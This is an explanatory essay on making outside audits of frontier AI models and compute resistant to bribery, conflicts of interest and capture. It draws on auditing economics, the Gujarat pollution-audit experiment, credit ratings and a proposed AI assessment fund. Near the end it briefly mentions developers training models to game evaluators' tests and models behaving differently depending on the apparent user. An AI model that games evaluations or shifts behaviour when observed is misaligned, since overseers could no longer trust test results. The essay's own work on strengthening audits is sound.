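# Designing AI Audits That Resist Bribery and Conflicts of Interest

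## How an audit can be bought

In an audit, one party checks another's conduct or claims so that a third party can rely on the result. Accountants audit company accounts, engineers audit factory emissions and public building works, and garages test car exhausts on behalf of the state. Governments and AI companies are now turning to outside auditors to check the most capable AI models, and some proposals would extend the checks to the chips used to train them. In many of the older fields, the company being audited picks the auditor and pays the fee, so an unwelcome report can cost the auditor money.

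Every audit has a client, an auditor and a supervisor. The client is the party under audit, whether or not it pays. The auditor is the person or organisation that checks the client and writes the report, and may be called an inspector, assessor or evaluator. The supervisor, usually a regulator, relies on the report and oversees the auditor. For example, accounting firms audit the companies listed on American stock exchanges. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the supervisor of these firms has been the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects them and can sanction them. A false pass is an auditor's report that a client meets a standard when it does not.

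Model evaluation means testing an AI model and its developer's safeguards for dangerous abilities or behaviour. An evaluator might set the model to break into a practice computer network, or try to talk it past the filters that should stop it from helping to build a weapon. The evaluator depends on the developer for access as well as money. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Developers who do open their internal systems negotiate a separate contract each time, on terms the public rarely sees, and have a large say in when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

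Compute inspection means checking where AI chips are and what their owners use them for. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips running together in large data centres, so the hardware is one of the few physical traces of AI development. An inspector could count the chips in a building and check their serial numbers against sales records, or search records of power use and computing jobs for an undeclared training run. The client might be a cloud company, an AI developer or a government that has signed an agreement. A false pass would be a report that every chip is in place when some have gone elsewhere, or that a data centre served ordinary customers when it was training a model above an agreed limit.

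### Bribery, conflict of interest and capture

A bribe is a payment or favour that both sides know is meant to buy a false or softened report. A conflict of interest is a stake that gives the auditor reason to favour the client, whether or not they have made a deal. An auditor who earns half their annual income from one client has a conflict of interest from the start of the job, but may still write an honest report. Capture is a lasting state in which an auditor or a supervisor serves the client's interest instead of the public's. Bribes can lead to it, but so can friendship, reliance on the client for information, or the hope of a job.

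American accounting around 2000 had examples of most of this. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) recounts how Waste Management overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and how US regulators found that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had conspired to hide the accurate figures. Andersen's failure at the energy company Enron looks less deliberate and more like capture, because staff moved between the two firms and Andersen's leaders overruled its internal watchdogs' recommendations about the Enron account.

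A similar worry applies to embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed them in September 2026. In an interview with the journalist Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", which can happen without a bribe.

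### When a corrupt deal is possible

The economics of corrupt enforcement goes back to Becker and Stigler (1974), who considered in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* how to pay law enforcers so that they do not sell their silence. Their proposals included rewards for enforcers and a bond that each would post in advance. Jean Tirole added a three-level structure in a 1986 paper on collusion in organisations. Someone at the top cannot see what someone at the bottom is doing and hires a monitor to find out. The monitor and the person at the bottom can then agree to hide what the monitor saw. To prevent this, the person at the top has to make disclosure worth more to the monitor than the person at the bottom would pay for silence.

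Suppose a client falls short of a standard and the auditor knows it. Let G be the client's gain from a false pass, and R the future business the auditor would lose by reporting honestly. The supervisor discovers a false pass with probability p. If that happens, the auditor pays a penalty F and loses a reputation worth L, and the client pays a penalty P. Let m be the moral cost, the sum that would just compensate the auditor for the discomfort of lying.

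An honest report costs the auditor R. A false pass costs the auditor p(F + L) on average, plus m. The bribe has to cover the difference:

least the auditor would accept = p(F + L) + m − R

The client gains G and faces an expected penalty of pP:

most the client would pay = G − pP

A deal is possible when the client's maximum is above the auditor's minimum. Collecting the penalties on one side gives

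**G + R > p(F + L + P) + m**

In an invented example, G = $50 million, R = $3 million, F + L = $20 million, P = $100 million and m = 0. The left side is $53 million and the penalties total $120 million, so p must exceed 53/120, or about 44%, to rule out a deal. If the supervisor catches only one false pass in five, the auditor would accept anything above $1 million and the client would pay up to $30 million, which leaves $29 million for them to split. If the supervisor catches half, the client would pay nothing, because its expected penalty of $50 million equals its gain.

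*Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) derives a similar condition for a police officer or building inspector who has caught an offender. In that version, G is the fine the offender escapes, and R, the lost business that favours a bribe, is replaced by a reward for reporting the offence, which discourages one. In both versions, only the sum of the penalties matters, because a client who wants a false pass must compensate the auditor for the auditor's risk. A dollar added to the client's penalty therefore deters bribery as much as a dollar added to the auditor's. This matters when the auditor is a small non-profit and the client is a very large company, because a fine can't take more from the auditor than it owns.

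The condition identifies when a deal would profit both sides, but they may still fail to reach one. Polinsky and Shavell describe two obstacles. An enforcer who has taken a bribe can threaten to report the offence anyway and ask for more, and an offender who foresees this will not pay in the first place. Each side may also misjudge what the other would accept. Repeated dealings probably weaken both obstacles, since an auditor who hopes to be paid again next year has reason to keep a bargain, and each side learns what the other will accept.

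The inequality leaves out extortion, in which an auditor demands money from a client that deserves to pass by threatening to fail it. Polinsky and Shavell show that generous rewards for reporting violations discourage bribery but also make this threat more credible.

### Future business and the auditor's reputation

R and L are the two hardest terms to observe, and the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo gave the standard account of both in 1981. Simunic and Stein set out the argument step by step in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (1986). An auditor's first year with a client is more expensive than later years because the auditor has to learn the business. Rival auditors know this and bid for new clients at a first-year price below cost, a practice known as low-balling. The winner recovers the loss through later fees that exceed the cost of the work. Those later profits,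 which are R in the inequality, exist only while the client stays, so a client can pressure the auditor by threatening to leave.

DeAngelo also described an opposing incentive. An auditor caught cheating for one client may lose all the others, so the profits from those other clients, which are part of L, work like a forfeitable bond. A large firm with many clients has more to lose, so on this argument it should be harder to corrupt than a small one.

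Simunic and Stein doubted this reasoning, which depends on a learning curve in auditing that nobody had demonstrated empirically when they wrote, and on competitive bidding whenever a client changes auditor. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) later gave some support to the reputation argument. It found that among companies in possible distress, larger clients were more likely to receive a going-concern report, an auditor's warning that the company may not survive. If fear of losing fees had been the stronger force, auditors should have treated larger clients more gently.

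But particular people within a firm write the report, and their R and L can differ from the firm's. Moore, Tetlock and their co-authors observe that the career of the partner in charge may depend on keeping one client, even when the accounting firm could easily survive losing it. For this partner R is large, while much of L falls on colleagues. Moore and his co-authors also list the parts of R in accounting: managers hire and fire their auditors, auditors take jobs with clients, and accounting firms sell clients other services. By 1999 those other services brought in 66% of the major firms' revenue and 70% of their profit. An AI evaluator's R might include the next contract, early access to the next model and a job offer from the developer.

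### The false pass that nobody pays for

The smallest bribe the auditor would accept, p(F + L) + m − R, can be negative. In the example, this happens whenever the chance of detection is below 15%, because the $3 million of future business then outweighs the expected penalty. Such an auditor would issue a false pass without being paid for it or even discussing it with the client. A search for bribes would find nothing, because the conflict of interest alone is enough to produce the false pass.

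So each safeguard serves two purposes, and it may serve one much better than the other. The table shows both thresholds recalculated with one term of the example changed at a time. The sizes of the changes are arbitrary, and nobody has measured these quantities for AI audits.

| Safeguard | Change in the example | Detection needed to rule out a bribe | Detection needed to rule out an unpaid false pass |
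|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.2% | 15% |
| Someone other than the client appoints and pays the auditor | R falls from $3m to zero | 41.7% | 0% |
| Rotation of auditors, or a cooling-off period before they may join a client | R falls from $3m to $1m | 42.5% | 5% |
| Extra pay for an accurate report | A $5m reward offsets R | 40% | 0% |
| Fines, loss of licence, published records of auditors' accuracy | F + L rises from $20m to $40m | 37.9% | 7.5% |
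| Heavier penalties for the client | P rises from $100m to $200m | 24.1% | 15% |
| Professional training and norms | m rises from zero to $5m | 40% | 0% |
| Less riding on a single result | G falls from $50m to $25m | 23.3% | 15% |
| Back-checks, meaning second measurements by someone independent | p rises | 44.2% | 15% |

Back-checks raise the actual chance of detection towards the thresholds without changing the thresholds themselves. Taking the choice of auditor away from the client barely affects bribery in this example, because R is small compared with G, but it eliminates false passes given without a bribe. Doubling the client's penalty makes bribes much harder to arrange but does not deter an auditor who shades a report on their own initiative. The relative effects of these measures would change with other figures. For example, if an evaluator gets most of its income from two or three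 AI developers, R could be about as large as its whole budget.

### Bias the auditor does not notice

All of this assumes an auditor who knows the truth and weighs whether to tell it. Moore, Tetlock and their co-authors think that such auditors are probably the exception, and that unconscious bias causes far more of the damage. They call the process moral seduction. People with a stake in a conclusion notice the evidence for it and pick holes in the evidence against it, and research has found the same tendency in professional auditors. The form of the work adds to the problem, because an accounting auditor assesses figures that the client has already prepared, and people are readier to approve somebody else's slanted proposal than to make one of their own.

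They also offer a hypothesis about how small concessions could have grown until Andersen approved Enron's accounts. In the first year, the auditor accepts an accounting practice that barely complies with the rules. In the second, the client slightly breaks the rules, and the auditor ignores it to avoid having to explain the first decision. In the third, the auditor endorses a clear violation, hoping the client will correct it before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and client are covering up the problem together. At each step, an honest report would bring a certain, immediate loss, while silence would bring an uncertain penalty later, and people facing that choice tend to take the risk.

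Experiments support the claim that the bias is sincere. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that affiliation with an interested party swayed people's judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public statements, which suggests that they believed what they said.

If that is right, neither the expected penalty for lying, p(F + L), nor the moral cost m will deter an auditor who sincerely believes a report is fair, because the auditor does not think of it as lying. Higher fines will therefore do little. Future business still influences the auditor's judgement, which is a reason to reduce R directly.

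It is less certain how much weight to give unconscious bias. Moore, Tetlock and their co-authors concede that there is only indirect evidence on whether clients' power to hire and fire auditors harms audit quality, and that studies of consulting fees have reached conflicting conclusions. Some dishonesty is also clearly conscious. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a complete audit report often sold for less than it would have cost to take the readings. Some auditors presumably took no readings, which could only be deliberate. Unconscious bias has the most room when auditors have to interpret what they find, so it is a much greater risk in judging whether a model's safeguards are adequate than in counting chips in a data centre.

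### How researchers measure an auditor's honesty

Asking people about corruption gives only a rough measure of it. *Corruption in Developing Countries* (Olken and Pande, 2012) reviews a study of village road projects in Indonesia that compared residents' suspicions with the money actually missing. A 10% rise in missing money made a villager only 0.8% more likely to report any corruption. Villagers were good at spotting inflated prices but poor at spotting short deliveries of materials, which accounted for most of the theft. In other research in Indonesia, observers rode with truck drivers and recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments on some 300 trips. Drivers surveyed about comparable trips reported about double what the observers saw.

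The better method is to measure the same thing twice and compare the results. In the road study, engineers estimated the true cost by digging samples out of the finished roads, surveying local prices and asking villagers about wages, then subtracted that estimate from what the village said it had spent. Some material is always lost in construction, so the researcher, Benjamin Olken, also built several short test roads where he knew nobody had stolen anything, and adjusted the method until it showed zero corruption on those. On the real projects, missing spending averaged about 24% of the cost.

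A back-check applies the same idea to an auditor. In Gujarat, an independent technical agency visited plants unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same spots. Emissions vary, so a single mismatch proves little. Over many pairs of readings, though, honest errors should make the auditor's figures sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the agency's, so chance is unlikely to explain figures that are repeatedly lower.

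Auditors' reports alone can sometimes raise suspicion. Honest measurements should spread smoothly across a legal limit, so a cluster of results just under it and a gap just above it suggest that someone has changed failing results into passing ones. Duflo and colleagues found such bunching in Gujarat, and they suggest that a narrow pass attracts less attention from the regulator than a very clean one. Bunching can also be innocent, since a client may control its emissions to stay slightly inside the limit. Only a second measurement can show whether the client did that or the auditor made up the result.

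Researchers can also compare auditors who are paid in different ways. However, honest and dishonest auditors may seek out different contracts, so differences in their reports could reflect their character rather than the effect of their pay. Duflo and colleagues dealt with this by randomly assigning plants to the two systems and by following auditors who worked under both at the same time. If the same auditor reports differently depending on who pays, the auditor's character cannot explain the difference.

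None of these methods reveals the auditor's motive. A persistent gap in the client's favour looks the same whether the auditor took a bribe, feared losing next year's contract or sincerely believed the conclusion the client wanted.

The methods transfer more easily to AI hardware than to models. Honest inspectors who count the same chips should reach the same number, but honest evaluators may disagree about a model because, as Krywko reported in September 2026, no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves. The model's behaviour may also vary between evaluators. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found that leading models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but two honest teams could still get different results. Something like Olken's test roads might help. A supervisor could give evaluators a model with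 a known dangerous ability hidden in it and record how many report it.

### Honest auditors and better-behaved clients

A safeguard can make auditors more truthful without changing what clients do. Clients have a reason to change only if the supervisor reads the reports and acts on them. Before the Gujarat experiment, the state regulator thought audit reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality, so even an honest report would have had no consequences for the plant.

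An auditor who takes bribes still deters clients from breaking the rules to some extent, because bribes cost money. In one of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, the fine is $10,000 and the enforcer has enough bargaining power to extract 70% of it, so an offender who gets caught pays the enforcer a $7,000 bribe instead of the fine. An auditor who gives false passes for free, to keep a client happy, deters violations even less.

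The share of clients that pass is a bad measure of both client improvement and auditor leniency, because a rise in passes might mean that clients have improved or that auditors have become more lenient. Duflo and colleagues measured the two separately. They judged the auditors by the gap between audit readings and back-checks, and the plants by an independent survey of emissions about six months after the last audit visit.

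Clients and auditors also adapt. Olken and Pande conclude from their review that anti-corruption measures often lose force over time as officials find other ways to profit. An AI developer that can no longer influence its evaluator might train its next model specifically to do well on the evaluator's tests, and the evaluator would then truthfully report a pass that meant very little. Or the developer might release the model despite an honest, damaging report, if no supervisor had the power to stop it.

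## Who appoints and pays the auditor

An auditor has much less to lose by reporting honestly if the client can't choose or dismiss them. An experiment in Gujarat in 2009 and 2010 is the fullest test of whether this changes what auditors report. Duflo and colleagues worked with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's environmental regulator, to replace client-paid audits at a few hundred factories with a system in which outsiders appointed, paid and checked the auditors.

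### The system that the experiment replaced

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit annual environmental audits, because government inspections seemed to be failing. The scheme was the first of its kind in India. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and sent their report to both the factory and the regulator.

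The court foresaw the conflict of interest and added safeguards. Every audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, and the regulator had to recertify the team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate, which would also void its reports on other plants. A plant that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

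Gujarat had mandatory rotation and severe penalties on paper, but these were not enough to produce reliable reports while plants chose their auditors and the regulator rarely checked the results. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all admitted to the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed them up. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants that stayed in the old system during the experiment reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000.

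### Four changes at once

The researchers began with 633 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly assigned half of them to a new system. They then applied the same eligibility test to both halves and dropped the plants that the audit rules did not cover. That left 473 plants, nearly all of them textile factories, with 233 in the new system and 240 in the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

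1. The researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to accept the result.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These colleges audited only a more polluting class of plant, so they never competed for the same work.
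4. In the second year, the auditor's fee depended on accuracy.

In the second year, the researchers based each auditor's fee on accuracy. They subtracted each back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by that pollutant's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its readings vary. They averaged these scores separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000, so accuracy pay did not raise the total cost of the audits.

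More auditors wanted to join than the new system needed. Each received plants in proportion to its number of certified teams, and could use its remaining capacity to work for plants in the old system. In the first year 9 of the 42 audit firms worked under both systems, and in the second year 15 of 34 did.

### False passes and readings just below the limit

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants in the old system, without warning the auditors, to compare the two groups. Auditors in the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for particles in boiler smoke, and that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checkers found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

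Under the old system, auditors reported about 85% of readings across all pollutants as within the limit, while back-checkers found about 56%. The difference of 29 percentage points is the rate of false passes. Under the new system, this rate was 23 points lower, a reduction of about 80%. The excess of readings in the narrow band below the limit fell by 69%.

Some auditors remained dishonest under the new system. 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. The gap in pass rates disappeared for air pollutants as a group, but about two-fifths of it remained for water pollutants.

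Auditors in the old system also understated pollution, by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the new system removed about 70% of that bias. For one common measure of organic pollution in waste water, a standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre, nearly seven times the legal limit of 30.

### What the plants did

In the independent survey that followed the audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, reports this as a 28% cut in emissions. Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

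However, hardly any more plants met the legal limits. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions, and many of them still exceeded the limits.

The regulator's enforcement practices probably explain this pattern. When its inspectors found pollution at up to 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. More honest auditing changed plants' behaviour only where the regulator was likely to punish the violations auditors reported.

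The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. A few plants in the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and her co-authors think the extreme readings were genuine, since the same plants had records of violations and other samples from them were also very dirty. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300, but the benefit estimate depends on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

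### Which part did the work

The experiment measured only the combined effect of all four changes, so its figures don't show how much of the 80% reduction came from any one of them, such as the random draw. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and the false-pass figures come from the last season of the second year, when all four were in force.

Duflo and her co-authors argue that several of the parts would have been weak alone:

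- If a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses, the plant can shop around for a lenient one.
- If back-checks are added to a market in which plants choose, a reputation for leniency still brings in customers.
- If auditors are assigned at random but the price is left to fall below the cost of the work, they will not take the readings.
- If auditors earn more but nobody checks them, they can keep the extra money, or return some of it to the plant, and report as before.

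These arguments come from economic theory, and the experiment did not test them. But they fit the distinction between two reasons an auditor might give a false pass. Random assignment and a central pool discourage false passes given to keep a client, while back-checks make it riskier to give one for a bribe.

Over the two years, auditors reported readings as within the limit 15 percentage points less often at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. The difference was 18 points when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, so the new system did not work simply by attracting more honest firms. Nor did it work by giving firms more money to do better work everywhere, because the extra income would have helped them in both groups. Some firms employed several teams and may have sent their most careful people to the assigned plants, but even then the new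 system would have caused the difference.

The higher fee probably mattered mostly because it covered the cost of a proper audit. Auditors in the new system received about 21,000 rupees more per audit than the going rate, but a firm that had previously taken no samples had to spend about 26,000 more to do the job properly. On average, then, honest auditors did not gain much from the new system, although some would have made more than before.

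The timing of the accuracy pay gives some evidence of its effect. Auditors in the new system reported more pollution from the start of the first year, before their fees depended on accuracy, so the other three changes had some effect on their own. Their readings then drifted down, which the researchers attribute to plants becoming cleaner. When accuracy pay began, the readings rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to readings in the old system, which stayed flat.

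This suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, but it is weaker evidence than the rest because the researchers did not compare plants with and without accuracy pay over the same period. They had to assume that nothing else changed when the bonus began, but auditors also received their first-year scores, to show them how the formula worked, and a new draw brought in a somewhat different mix of firms. The old system also had no back-checks until the end, so the jump is in reported pollution, not in measured accuracy. Researchers in other fields have been better able to isolate the effect of paying auditors for accuracy.

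Back-checks also appeared to have a smaller effect of their own. Auditors in the old system had no reason to expect them until the final season. After a firm had been back-checked, its reports on plants in the old system became more accurate, presumably because it realised it might be checked again. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

A government that wanted Gujarat's results would be safest copying the whole package of reforms. If it only assigned auditors at random, it would have to rely on theory to predict how large the effect would be, and perhaps whether there would be any effect.

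### What Gujarat and India adopted

Gujarat permanently adopted much of the package. In January 2015 the regulator issued a revised scheme that cited the experiment. According to 3ie, a non-profit that helped to fund the research, the scheme provided for random allocation of auditors, a predetermined fee and re-checks by academic experts. Since March 2015 the regulator's software has assigned auditors at random, so neither officials nor auditors can influence the assignments. The regulator was still assigning auditors at random for the 2020–21 audit year, according to its orders, which are reproduced in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

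The permanent scheme appears to have dropped accuracy pay, which 3ie does not list among the reforms that Gujarat adopted. During the experiment, the researchers raised the money for the central pool and plants paid nothing, whereas under the permanent scheme plants pay a fixed cost for their audits, according to J-PAL. This should matter little if a plant cannot change the amount or withhold it from an auditor it dislikes, but the experiment did not test this arrangement. Neither J-PAL nor 3ie reports a new comparison of audits with back-checks, so it is unclear whether the improvement lasted. Duflo and her co-authors had warned that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors over time.

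India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) adopted random assignment nationally in the Environment Audit Rules, issued on 29 August 2025. Rule 13 requires auditors to be assigned to projects at random. But rule 3 also allows auditors to do audits assigned by a project's owner, and rule 12 mentions such assignments too. The rules do not specify whether owners can assign the audits that the law requires or only voluntary ones. Random assignment will remain effective if owners can assign only voluntary audits, but if they can also assign required ones, they will be able to choose their auditors much as plants in Gujarat once did.

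The rules omit the other parts of the Gujarat package or leave them undecided. Rule 14 leaves the fee and how it reaches the auditor to later guidelines. The rules include no central pool, random back-checks or pay for accuracy. Government inspections will continue, and an official's report generally prevails over an auditor's when they conflict. These inspections could expose some false passes, but an auditor can estimate the risk of being caught only if the inspections follow a known pattern. The rules ban gifts, financial interests in the client and audits of one's own earlier work, and they allow the government to suspend or debar auditors for misconduct. Gujarat's old system also had similar penalties. A legal commentary, Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, adds that unclear lines of authority and a lack of transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

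The scheme has been slow to start. On 18 March 2026 the ministry chose a government body to run it for five years, according to the National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*. In late May the council still said that application forms for auditors would be available soon. It also disowned some draft guidelines, which had gone online by mistake during website testing, according to its *Corrigendum*. The decisions about fees, on which much of the scheme's independence depends, were therefore still to come.

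### What credit ratings show about the payer

Credit ratings come closer to isolating the effect of payment. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. The large American agencies used to sell their ratings to investors, but in the 1970s they began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's changed first and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974, so for a few years issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P for rating the same bonds.

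John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used this interval in a 2012 paper, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* While investors were paying S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's ratings of the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, because the issuer was likely to pay larger fees or had weaker credit. If S&P had become more optimistic about all borrowers, its ratings should have risen more evenly.

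Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, and S&P might have been too harsh before. The study also covers only one change at one agency. But later comparisons also suggest that conflicts of interest affect ratings. Duflo and her co-authors cite two of them. In a 2011 study, Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that the two differed more about companies that could bring the issuer-paid agency more business. Griffin and Tang studied complex securities backed by loans, and found that the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than a team at the same agency that was closer to the commercial side. This suggests that who pays can affect some of an agency's staff more than others.

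An investor-paid agency may also improve the work of its issuer-paid rivals. Han Xia studied what happened when Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors, began to rate companies that S&P already covered. In a paper published in 2014, Xia found that S&P's ratings of those companies then followed their credit risk more closely, apparently because S&P was worried about its reputation. Egan-Jones had not replaced S&P or changed how S&P earned its money. It had given investors another opinion to compare with S&P's. (Rivalry between agencies that are all paid by issuers is a different matter.)

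Having investors pay for ratings also creates problems. A rating soon becomes public, so investors can use it without paying, and an investor who already owns a bond may not welcome a downgrade. For AI models, the closest equivalents to investors might be insurers, large business customers or governments. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has good reason to want the truth about a model, but a customer whose products already depend on the model may not want to hear bad news about it.

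### Designated auditors in South Korea

In South Korea, companies pay their auditors but cannot always choose them. A 2017 law, passed after a large accounting scandal at a shipbuilder, lets most listed companies choose their auditors for six years, then has the financial regulator designate one for the next three. The regulator had already been designating auditors for individual companies it considered risky, such as those with heavy debts or those that had broken accounting rules.

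Jeong-Bon Kim and Cheong Yi studied the older practice in a 2009 paper, *Does Auditor Designation by the Regulatory Authority Improve Audit Quality?* They compared companies' discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that rests on managers' judgement instead of cash received or spent. Managers who want to inflate profits often do so by raising these accruals. Companies with regulator-designated auditors had lower discretionary accruals than companies that had chosen a new auditor themselves, which suggests that designated auditors were stricter.

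This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. Nobody checked the same accounts a second time, and low accruals are only an indirect sign of honest reporting. The regulator also selected companies because they looked risky, and such companies may have become more careful once they knew it was watching. The results might not apply to the ordinary companies that the 2017 law covers.

The main complaint about the newer rule has been cost. A designated auditor negotiates its fee with a company that cannot easily choose another auditor, and audit fees rose sharply after the reform. The same law introduced standard audit hours, so designation was not the only cause. A new auditor also has to learn the company's business, which takes both the auditor's and the client's time. Gujarat avoided the bargaining problem by fixing the fee in advance. If a supervisor appoints auditors without setting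 their fees, the auditors can charge more because clients cannot easily leave, and the resulting complaints could erode political support for the system.

### A pooled fund for AI evaluations

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a central pool called the AI Assessment Fund. Many evaluators are small organisations that could come to depend on contracts with one developer, and Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropic money too unpredictable to replace those contracts.

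The leading AI companies would supply most of the money. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each contribute 0.05% of what it invests in equipment and buildings for general-purpose AI. They put this at about $10 million to $50 million for a leading company, and compare it with what large American companies pay for financial audits. Each contribution would rise automatically with the company's AI investment, and philanthropists could add to the fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, would bring the founding companies together and provide the initial funding.

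The fund, not the developer, would choose and pay the evaluator. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Evaluators would have to show that they have experience attacking AI systems to find weaknesses and that their own security is good. The fund would also approve evaluation methods, replace evaluators after they had worked with one company for a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference.

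Compared with Gujarat, this is about half of a package:

| | Gujarat experiment | Gujarat since 2015 | India's 2025 rules | Proposed AI fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Random draw | Random draw by software | Random draw, but project owners may also assign audits | The fund's managers |
| Where the money comes from | Pool raised by the researchers | Plants, at a fixed cost | Left to guidelines | AI companies, with some philanthropy |
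| Random back-checks | Yes, on 20% of readings | Re-checks by academic auditors | No | No |
| Pay tied to accuracy | In the second year | Not among the listed reforms | No | No |
| Who can punish the client | State regulator | State regulator | Central and state authorities | Nobody, unless governments act |

The lack of back-checks is probably the most serious gap. The fund should make auditors less likely to give false passes to protect future fees. But a developer could still offer them other favours, such as a separate research grant, and nobody would routinely repeat the evaluation to check the report.

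The fund could also come to depend on the companies, as evaluators do now. Suppose five developers each provide a fifth of its income. If contributions are voluntary, a developer unhappy with a harsh report can threaten to leave, and the fund's managers may start to favour evaluators who cause less trouble. Results could then become softer even if no evaluator felt any pressure. A legal duty to contribute would remove the threat, and payment several years in advance would remove it at least until the next round of contributions.

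Koivula and Tlaie also want the fund to guarantee evaluators sufficient access, perhaps through secure environments where they can test a model without being able to copy it. But a private fund cannot force a developer to open its internal systems. In Gujarat, the regulator that wrote to plants in the new system could cut off their electricity. An evaluator sent by a voluntary fund would have to negotiate with the developer, which could give a friendly evaluator more time and better access than a critical one.

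### When few evaluators are qualified

Drawing auditors at random works well only if the list contains qualified, independent evaluators. Many engineers can measure particles in a chimney, but few people can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and some of those few work for the developers. If the draw picks an evaluator who lacks the skill, an honest report may still miss the danger.

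The objection is serious because an audit exposes a problem only if the evaluator both finds it and reports it. Suppose a developer's preferred evaluator would find a dangerous ability 80% of the time and report it in 60% of those cases. The public would learn of it 48% of the time. An evaluator drawn from a long list of mixed quality might find it only 50% of the time but report it in 95% of those cases. The public would then learn of it 47.5% of the time, so it would be no better off with the more honest evaluator.

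The remedy is to test evaluators' competence before the draw. If every evaluator on the list could find the ability at least 70% of the time, the total would rise to 66.5% or more. Gujarat did a simple version of this by drawing only from auditors the regulator had certified and giving each firm no more work than its teams could handle. An AI fund could go further and admit only candidates who found a dangerous ability hidden in a test model. Separate lists for cyber attacks, biology and loss of control would also make it less likely that an expert in one field had to judge another.

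Strict tests leave few qualified evaluators, which makes a random draw easier to predict. If only two qualify, a developer knows it will get one of them and can befriend both. The draw then adds little, but the developer still has no say in the appointment, which could matter more than the randomness. Random selection mainly protects against a corrupt or captured official who would assign a lenient auditor to a favoured developer. When very few evaluators qualify, a supervisor could choose the most suitable one and publish the reasons, as long as somebody else checks a sample of the audit reports.

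Duflo and her co-authors suggest that in complex fields, such as financial auditing, it may be better to assign an auditor for more than a year, because each new auditor needs time to learn the system. The same probably applies to frontier models, where an evaluator may spend weeks setting up tests and learning the developer's tools. However, a longer assignment would also give the evaluator and the developer more time to form a close relationship.

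The shortage matters less for simple compute inspections, such as counting chips and matching serial numbers. These take training but not rare expertise, so a supervisor could keep a long list of inspectors and draw from it for each visit. Working out from computing records whether a data centre has hidden a training run takes much scarcer skills, so the supervisor might have to appoint a specialist directly.

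## What happens when auditors compete for clients

Clients can't choose their auditor when the auditor is drawn at random or appointed by the supervisor. Most audit markets, and most American proposals for auditing AI developers, let the client choose and rely on licences to keep auditors honest. Auditors in these markets compete for work, and competition usually gives clients more of what they want, which is often a passing result.

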